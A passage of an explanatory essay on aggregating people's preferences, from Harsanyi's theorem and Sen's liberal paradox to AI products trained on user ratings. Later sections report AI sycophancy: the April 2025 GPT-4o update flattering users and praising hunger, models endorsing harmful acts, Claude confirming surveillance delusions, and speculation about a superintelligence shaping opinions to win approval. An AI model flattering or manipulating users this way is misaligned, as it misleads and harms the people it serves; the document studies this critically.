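*W* is the observer's score, *U*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is the weight that the observer gives to that person.

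*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain how assumptions about gambles lead to addition. Suppose a sister and brother both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each of their scales. The sister would be equally happy with an apple or with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so an apple scores 0.6 for her. By the same method, a strawberry scores 0.5 for her brother.

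In one coin toss, heads gives the sister an apple and her brother a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives her an apple and him a coconut, and tails gives her a coconut and him a strawberry. Each child has the same chances in both tosses, so neither has a reason to prefer either toss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the Pareto principle then requires the observer to be indifferent too. The observer can be indifferent only if pleasing both children is worth exactly as much as pleasing the sister alone plus pleasing the brother alone.

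The observer's score for the apple and the strawberry is therefore 0.6 × *w* + 0.5 × *v*, where *w* is the value of giving the sister a banana while her brother gets a coconut, and *v* is the value of the reverse. The proof shows that such weights exist but not what they are. An observer who set *w* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1, and so gave the sister every spare banana, would satisfy all three assumptions.

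Some people would reject the assumptions because of these coin tosses. In the first toss, the children always do equally well or equally badly, and in the second, one of them always does better. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss even though neither child prefers it. Greaves counts this as a principled reason to doubt the Pareto principle for gambles in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to the first, but the expected sum is the same either way. A utilitarian can reply that unfair treatment is itself bad for the second patient, and that the sum should include this harm.

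To get equal weights, Harsanyi adds a fourth assumption, that the observer treats everyone alike. He supports it with a thought experiment in which people choose between two societies without knowing who they will be, and assume an equal chance of being anyone. Someone who followed expected utility theory would choose the society with the higher average utility. John Rawls used a very similar thought experiment to argue for protecting the worst off. Harsanyi thought Rawls relied on an irrational decision rule, one based only on the worst possible outcome.

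### The choice of scale

Equal weights mean little unless everyone's utilities are on the same scale, and people's choices do not determine that scale. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday. Two score the seaside at 1 and the mountains at 0, and the third does the reverse.

| | Seaside | Mountains |
|---|---|---|
| First friend | 1 | 0 |
| Second friend | 1 | 0 |
| Third friend | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |
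| Total after multiplying the third friend's scores by ten | 2 | 10 |

The seaside wins by 2 to 1. If we multiply the third friend's scores by ten, the mountains win by 10 to 2, but she would still make all the same choices. She still prefers the mountains, and if staying at home scored 0.4 for her, it now scores 4, so she is still indifferent between staying at home and a 40 per cent chance of the mountains. A machine could not learn which set of scores was right even if it watched every choice she made.

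The usual remedy is to normalise the scales, for example by scoring each person's favourite option 1 and least favourite 0. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) lists several economists who have developed forms of utilitarianism with normalised weights. Normalising gives the friends a definite answer, the seaside, and prevents anyone from getting their way just by claiming bigger numbers.

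Normalising everyone's preferences to a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is often false. Suppose two colleagues are ordering one dish to share. One slightly prefers satay to curry, and the other has a peanut allergy and could die from the satay. Satay scores 1 for the first colleague and 0 for the second, and curry scores the reverse, so the dishes tie.

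The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose two friends are choosing a holiday. One wants the seaside and the other wants the mountains. Each gives their favourite 1 and the other place 0, so the two places tie at 1 to 1. Then somebody suggests a week in a swamp. The first friend likes the swamp and the mountains equally little, so both score 0. The second friend hates swamps so much that the seaside seems nearly as good as the mountains by comparison, and its score rises from 0 to 0.9. The seaside now wins by 1.9 to 1 because of an option that nobody wanted. A superintelligence could offer almost any future, so its list would include paradises and tortures, and most ordinary wants would count for very little on a scale that ran from one to the other.

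### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi thought there was an alternative to normalising, because people compare each other's feelings all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip can usually work out who needs it most. He thought people do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes, education and background. They then assume that, after allowing for these differences, the other person's reactions are much like their own. He called this assumption the similarity postulate. It is easy to misuse, as when a man who hates fish underestimates how much a fish lover enjoys eating it.

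Harsanyi admitted that no observation could confirm the postulate, since nobody can feel what someone else feels. But he pointed out that people rely on the same assumption when they believe that others have feelings at all. Someone who accepts that a neighbour enjoys a good meal has little reason to insist that the size of the enjoyment is unknowable. This is a good reply to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless, but it doesn't make them accurate. A machine comparing a monk with a stockbroker would have to make much larger allowances for their differences than a family sharing a nut, whose members know each other well.

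He also thought that risks reveal how strongly people want things. If a student risks death to escape a government that has barred him from university, education seems to matter enormously to him. But the escape, like the third friend's choices, shows only proportions within one person's scale, in this case how much the student values education compared with his own safety. Another student who stays at home may value education just as much but value his safety more.

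### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Amartya Sen objected that, even with a common scale, the theorem might not support utilitarianism, because its numbers come from choices between gambles and utilitarians want to add up well-being. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen complained that the theorem has no separate notion of each person's utility that could be summed to give social welfare. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) describes Sen's view as being that the theory of gambles supplies only a ranking, whereas utilitarians need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

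Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much can depend on this. Suppose a machine can give two people five units of well-being each, or give ten to one and none to the other. A utilitarian thinks the two outcomes are equally good, since the total is ten in both. But suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being:

- five each: √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5
- ten and none: √10 + √0 ≈ 3.2

Now the equal outcome is better. The theorem allows this because the machine is still adding up utilities. The result is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

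The choice between the two views depends on how cautious people should be with their own well-being. Compare a moderately good life for certain with a coin toss between a life twice as good and a life with no well-being at all. The theorem leads towards prioritarianism if the certain life is better for someone, and to utilitarianism if the two options are equally good. Few people would accept the coin toss without hesitation, which makes the utilitarian reading seem less natural than Harsanyi supposed.

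Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by imagining an observer who already adds up people's well-being, as classical utilitarians do. They suppose that this observer's judgements can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's assumptions, and prove that the numbers inferred from gambles must then measure the same well-being the observer was adding. Any other observer who accepts the assumptions must also use a weighted sum of these amounts of well-being. This answers Sen's objection, but the weights can still be unequal, so it doesn't settle whose wants count for more.

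Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, but thinks the rest of the dispute is about words. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. She compares this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height, surface area or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word precise, not confusing two quantities. The designer of a machine would then have to choose a measure of well-being rather than discover one, and different choices would send food and medicine to different people.

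### The utility monster

People may differ greatly on whatever measure the designers choose. Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from anything than other people lose by giving it up. If a loaf of bread is worth 1 to each ordinary person and always worth 100 to the monster, a machine that maximises the total will give the monster every loaf and let everyone else starve.

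Prioritarianism helps a little. If we take the square root of each individual's well-being before adding, the monster's first loaf adds 10 to the total and its twenty-sixth adds just under 1. An ordinary person's first loaf adds exactly 1, so the monster gets twenty-five loaves before anyone else gets one. With normalised scales the monster has no advantage, because its best outcome scores 1 like everyone else's. But normalising would also leave out the extra suffering of a patient in agony who needs a hospital bed more than someone with a sprained wrist does.

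Utilitarians can reply that nobody has met a utility monster and that our intuitions about one may be unreliable. That reply is weaker when a machine could build one. The tiny blissful minds that worried Muehlhauser and Helm would collectively be a utility monster if each got more well-being than a human could from the same small amount of energy.

### Wants about other people

So far the friends and siblings have wanted things for themselves, but people also want things for others, or want others to go without. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. According to BLTC Research's summary of his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), equal respect requires us to count personal preferences and ignore external ones, because otherwise we count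 some people twice.

One of his examples is a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Ten residents want to swim and ten want to see plays. The only other resident never swims or goes to the theatre, but admires athletes and thinks the town should favour them. If this want counts, the pool wins by 11 to 10 because a neighbour thinks better of the swimmers, not because more people want to swim. A neighbour's dislike of actors, or of people of some race or religion, could have decided the vote in the same way.

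The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that this was double counting, since each of the twenty-one residents has had exactly one vote and ignoring the last resident would leave one person out. He seems to be right about the arithmetic. That leaves Dworkin with only a claim about fairness, that what I receive should not depend on how much my neighbours like me. A machine that counted every want equally would violate that principle.

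Generous wants are external too. Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that any argument for a welfare programme, or for charity, must depend on external preferences. Dworkin can answer that poor people want food and housing for themselves, so their personal preferences already support the programme. This answer works well if the machine can tell that a hungry man wants a meal more than a rich man wants a third car. If it only counts how many people want each thing, a poor minority may need the support of other people's generous wants, and Dworkin's rule would exclude those wants.

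The two kinds of want can also be hard to separate. A white student who wants only white classmates has a want about his own education, but he has it because of what he thinks other people deserve. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem for anyone who tries to "launder" people's preferences before adding them up.

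### Malice and envy

Harsanyi instead kept generous wants in the total and excluded antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that people's moral duties to each other come from general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. He still counted a sadist as a member of the moral community, but excluded the hostile part of the sadist's personality.

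Without such a rule, the wants of enough people can justify almost anything. Suppose a thousand spectators would each gain 1 unit from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 500. The total favours the spectacle by 500. A utilitarian who counts every want can reply that real crowds would gain less, that real victims would lose more, and that cruelty spreads. These replies are plausible, but they still make the man's safety depend on the size of the crowd.

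Harsanyi's rule is hard to apply because we cannot tell from the wants alone which of them are antisocial. Suppose a woman learns that a colleague earns more than she does for the same work, and wants his pay cut. Her resentment looks like a sense of justice if the difference is unfair, but like envy if he earns more because he works nights. Nobody can tell which it is without a view about fair pay, and that view has to come from outside the sum of wants. Harsanyi partly admitted this in a footnote, where he wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major advance for utilitarians, but left the matter for another occasion.

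The rule is also hard to reconcile with his theorem. Suppose two enemies would each rather lose a finger than see the other unharmed, so both prefer a fight to peace. The Pareto principle then requires the observer to prefer the fight too. Harsanyi could avoid this by applying his assumptions only to wants that have passed the moral test, but then the theorem cannot supply the test. The moral test also weakens preference autonomy, because what people want is no longer the final authority on what counts.

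### When everyone agrees and liberty still loses

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that the Pareto principle, which can seem almost too weak to argue with, can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. Minimal liberty, as he defines it, means that each person should have the final say on at least some private matters. In his examples, you should be able to have pink walls even if most of your neighbours would rather see white ones, and to sleep on your belly even if your community wants you to sleep on your back.

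His best-known illustration concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude and a lewd man rank three outcomes, here as Econlib gives them:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

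The prude would sooner suffer through the book himself than let it excite the other man. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort more. Suppose a machine has to choose for them:

1. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, liberty gives the decision to the prude, so nobody reading it is better.
2. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, liberty gives the decision to the lewd man, so his reading it is better.
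3. If the choice is between the two readers, both men prefer that the prude should read it, so by the Pareto principle that is better.

The rankings form a cycle, so whatever the machine picks, it either overrules one man's choice about his own reading or rejects an option both men prefer.

They could make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man promises not to. But the prude might give up after a chapter, and someone would then have to make him finish it. A machine powerful enough to enforce the deal would be frightening to live with. Another reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is to let people decide unanimously which rights they have and then use those rights as they like. Dworkin's rule gives a similar result. If the machine ignores what each man wants the other to read, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it. Both men would have preferred that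 only the prude read it, so this solution gives up the Pareto principle, on which Harsanyi's theorem depends.

According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that individual rights can still clash with the Pareto principle even if people can describe the same events in different ways.

Harsanyi would give liberty some weight without making it absolute. He thought people value choosing for themselves, and he added this value, which he called procedural utility, to the calculation. Suppose the best way for a man to spend his evening would produce 10 units of utility, and reading a novel would produce 8. If choosing freely is worth at least 2 units, the novel is permissible. Harsanyi also argued that utilitarians should look for the best general rules instead of judging each act separately. If people broke promises whenever this did slightly more good, nobody could rely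 on a promise, so a firm rule does better. These arguments would protect most private choices most of the time, but not the prude's choice if enough people cared enough about what he read.

### What people want from AI

People also disagree about how AI systems should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The answers came from an earlier survey, PRISM, which asked people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI language model should always behave.

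Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of people. Fewer than a quarter asked for each of the other values. Even those who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted the expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted facts that other people found offensive. A chatbot that reported only the expert consensus would satisfy the first group, but the last group would think it was censoring facts.

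People asked for opposite things on some matters. About 15 per cent mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. One person wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships. About 11 per cent mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will say. Of these, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected.

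These figures do not measure disagreement across the whole population, because the survey asked an open question and a person who didn't mention politeness may still have wanted it. The answers averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Two people who classified the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. But the people who disagreed about human-like behaviour and guardrails raised these subjects without prompting, which suggests that they care about them.

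Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise the common practice of asking people which of two answers they prefer and training a single model of human preferences on the results. The comparisons don't record why a person preferred an answer or how strongly. They also miss conditional preferences, such as wanting the AI never to sound human unless the user asks it to. When people want opposite things, a single model tends to follow the majority or settle on a compromise that suits neither side.

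Some of these conflicts disappear if each user can choose, for example, between a warm chatbot and a cold one. Guardrails are harder, because a model that helps one user build a weapon endangers other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. In their example of a failure, a recommendation system keeps people on a social network, as its owner wants, but makes politics more polarised.

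Voting can settle some shared questions, but it has limits. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no method based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: unanimous preferences must prevail, no one person may always decide the outcome, and the group's ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third. A method that also uses the strength of people's wants can escape Arrow's result, but it needs a common scale for comparing that strength between people. A vote also cannot decide beforehand who should take part in it. A superintelligence would affect young children and people not yet born, so somebody would have to decide how to count them before the vote.

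Korinek and Balwit conclude that complete social alignment is unattainable in practice, and that a machine can follow only a partial ranking, which orders some outcomes and leaves others unranked. A partial ranking can still be useful. In the example of the three friends, the seaside wins as long as the third friend's wants count for less than twice as much as anyone else's. If everyone agrees that her weight is between a half and one and a half, they can book the seaside without knowing it exactly. If her weight might be as high as three, they can't tell which option has the higher total. They could then go to the seaside this year and the mountains next year, because choosing a holiday does not commit them for good.

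## AI products trained on what users like

Companies already sell AI models that pursue a rough version of what people want. They collect users' opinions of a model's replies and train it to write more of the kind that people like. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and researchers have begun to measure how users fare when a model learns to please them.

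### How a rating becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies, and finally with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning step for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a request, and several reward signals score them. OpenAI then updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

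People cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers usually build a second model to predict their ratings. They show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. The second model, known as a preference model, gives each reply a score, and developers adjust it until its scores fit the choices people made. A common formula is:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

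If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The comparisons don't record people's reasons, so a reply that people prefer because it flatters them scores as high as one they prefer because it is right. Laukkonen and colleagues make the general point that such methods do not favour any system of values over another.

People also give their rating too early to know how things turned out. Suppose a man asks a chatbot at midnight whether to send his sister an angry message about their father's will. The chatbot calls the message brave, so he gives it a thumbs-up and sends the message. By Sunday his sister has stopped speaking to him. He is unlikely to go back and change the rating, and he may not blame the chatbot. If it had told him to wait until morning, he might have given it a thumbs-down. Some ratings also depend on predicting how satisfied the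 user will be, which people often get wrong.

### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

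OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to the model's use of memory and fresher data, and had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal and the thumbs signal each score two replies between 0 and 1, and each reply's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

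| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if the main signal has 80% of the weight | Total if it has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply, but the flattering one now wins.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down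 ratings that the new training had rewarded.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI, which did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the different changes.

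The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so crude that users complained. A slightly subtler model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use for months. A superintelligence trained the same way could presumably work out what kind of agreement each person would fail to recognize as flattery.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and many users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and begged to be able to choose the earlier model. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users, but it retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The users who protested wanted the version that had remained in service, not the April update, and many of them found it warmer than its successors.

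In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal because most ChatGPT users did not pay and so could not choose it.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some people objected mainly to losing the choice. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

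The protest lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent appealed to users' rights, and 28 per cent said nothing else could adequately replace it. The percentages overlap because a post could count under two headings.

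OpenAI saw some of this attachment as a fault. According to Wu, the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and a member of its technical staff wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were worse. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model good at responding to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

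That warning is serious, but it could easily be taken too far. If attachment to a model shows that the model has harmed someone, then nothing its users say in its favour can count. Elizabeth Barnes made the same complaint about outsiders who dismiss disabled people's contentment. People also grieve for things that were good for them. But the protest does not show that GPT-4o improved anyone's life. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from 381, all belonging to people who cared enough to post, and neither researcher measured how those people fared before or after losing the model. The posts are good evidence of what these users valued. A desire theorist would say that losing GPT-4o was bad for them in at least one respect, even if OpenAI was right to retire it.

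### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can show more because they compare people who received agreement with people who did not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on personal advice. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often eleven leading models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Another test used statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work. Among the replies that took a clear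 position, 47 per cent endorsed the act.

In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. On a seven-point scale, people who got agreement rated themselves more in the right than those who got criticism, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system instead of a person did not reduce these effects.

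Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view.

It is less clear that the agreement left them worse off. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had decided that the person was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues report that their estimates of the models' sycophancy held up when paid online workers judged the posts instead. But nobody had judged the real quarrels, which the researchers had steered towards ambiguous cases. Some of those participants may have been right, and someone who has done nothing wrong is not obviously better off for apologising. The researchers also compared the agreeable chatbot only with one that disapproved of the user, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may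 therefore come from criticism that made people too apologetic. The researchers measured intentions straight after one exchange, so they do not know how the relationships turned out.

The result about ratings holds despite most of these doubts. In the imagined quarrels, people preferred the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict, and a company that trained an AI on their preferences would get more replies like it.

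### Ratings in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues studied ordinary use instead, examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user by encouraging false beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or leading the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had a Claude model grade the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

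Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that ordinary coincidences proved it. In others, it wrote the full text of users' messages to their partners and relatives.

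The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from a separate set that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, in all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when the conversation showed that a user had come to hold a false belief. They were far below average when a user had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, sometimes protesting "it wasn't me". Users seem to have rated harmful conversations highly unless they noticed the harm in time.

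Sharma and colleagues try to judge harm by each user's own values, which answers some of the worries about Cheng's measure. But a grader has to guess those values from a single conversation, and a man who is now certain that his neighbours are spying on him would deny that he is worse off. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, so the user may have given it for a useful recipe near the start and not for the conspiracy theory at the end. Without a second version of each conversation, nobody can tell how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them.

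### A month with a friendly chatbot

A rating might also mislead because people tire of what they liked at first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in friendship, and the coldest was formal and distant. They assigned each person a version at random, and either personal matters or politics to talk about.

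| Measure | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, no clear difference |

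The preference for warm versions shrank over time, which the averages don't show. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4, because people had lost some interest in the warm versions and begun to like the cold ones more. Companies usually collect ratings from single conversations, when the advantage of warmth is largest.

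Sadness at parting, by contrast, grew over the month, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the gap between wanting and liking that Kent Berridge found in animals. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also talked about personal matters and the cold one about politics.

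Whether these people were worse off depends on the comparison. The study measured well-being mostly through participants' own answers to standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. By that measure, warmth neither helped nor harmed them. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 others who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that this difference arose because the political group had improved, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

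Calling the pattern dependency may also be too strong. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at losing something enjoyable, such as when a holiday ends, isn't necessarily a sign of dependency. The trial gives stronger evidence that people felt more attached to the warm versions and expected to want more AI companionship, without any measurable gain in their health. Such a daily habit isn't worthwhile if it takes time from friends or sleep, but the trial did not establish that it does. Four weeks of short, scheduled conversations also cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night for a year.

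### Feeds and homework

Social media companies had a similar problem earlier, though they relied less on users' opinions than on behaviour, such as clicks and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, and people said that these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. They also said that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose to the newest ones.

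This seems to be a reason to ask people what they want rather than infer it from their behaviour. Milli and colleagues found that a ranking based on users' stated preferences would show them less anger and hostility, but might also show them more posts they agreed with. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings were also stated preferences, and they similarly favoured responses that agreed with the user. Asking people avoids treating every click as a sign of what they want, but their answers may still favour flattery.

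Even an accurate record of each person's wants can miss something that they all want. In a 2023 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked more than a thousand American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, they wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many used the platforms because they did not want to be the only one missing out. A machine that observed only that a student opened TikTok every evening would correctly infer that she wanted to use it then, but not that she wished it did not exist.

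Homework may work the same way. A student could wish that nobody in the class used AI to write essays and still use it because everyone else does. A 2026 Stanford review of research on AI in education found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. But a student with an essay due in the morning would probably rate an AI that wrote it higher than one that offered explanations or practice. How much students learn is a less contested measure of harm than most, since learning is the purpose of homework. Still, someone who needs to pass one compulsory course and will never use the subject again might reasonably prefer the finished essay.

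### Whether better training helps

After the April update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block releases over problems with the model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good. It also gave users settings for a model's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings suit people who know what they want, but the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may turn the warmth up.

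The evidence on newer training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to draw out replies that disempower the user, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, as users did in their thumbs ratings, choosing from more replies should have made the selected ones more disempowering. Choosing from more replies made little difference in either direction. That is probably better than the result of training on raw thumbs ratings would be, but the preference model did not reliably discourage disempowering replies either.

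Kirk and colleagues found a less encouraging trend in models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave 100 of these models the same 100 prompts and scored each reply on a ten-point scale for how much it encouraged a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. They see some hope in the participants who slowly came to like the colder versions, because this suggests that a company could sell a less ingratiating product if it kept its customers past the first week.

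Developers could also ask for ratings later. If the man who wrote to his sister had rated the advice a month afterwards, his rating would have reflected the quarrel. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on such long-term feedback and suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users. But a system rewarded for someone's approval in a month has an incentive to shape that person's opinions during the month, as the formal models of changing preferences predict. Today's chatbots can do this only through conversation, which people can end, but a superintelligence could change much more of a person's life before asking how satisfied they were.

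Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to aim directly at human flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. They recognise that this could become paternalistic, so they want users to decide which goals a system helps them with. The man could tell his chatbot in a calm moment to argue with him whenever he wants to send an angry message. At midnight he would probably still give the argument a thumbs-down, so the developers would have to train the chatbot to weigh his earlier instruction more heavily than that rating.

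## Building in a designer's idea of the good life

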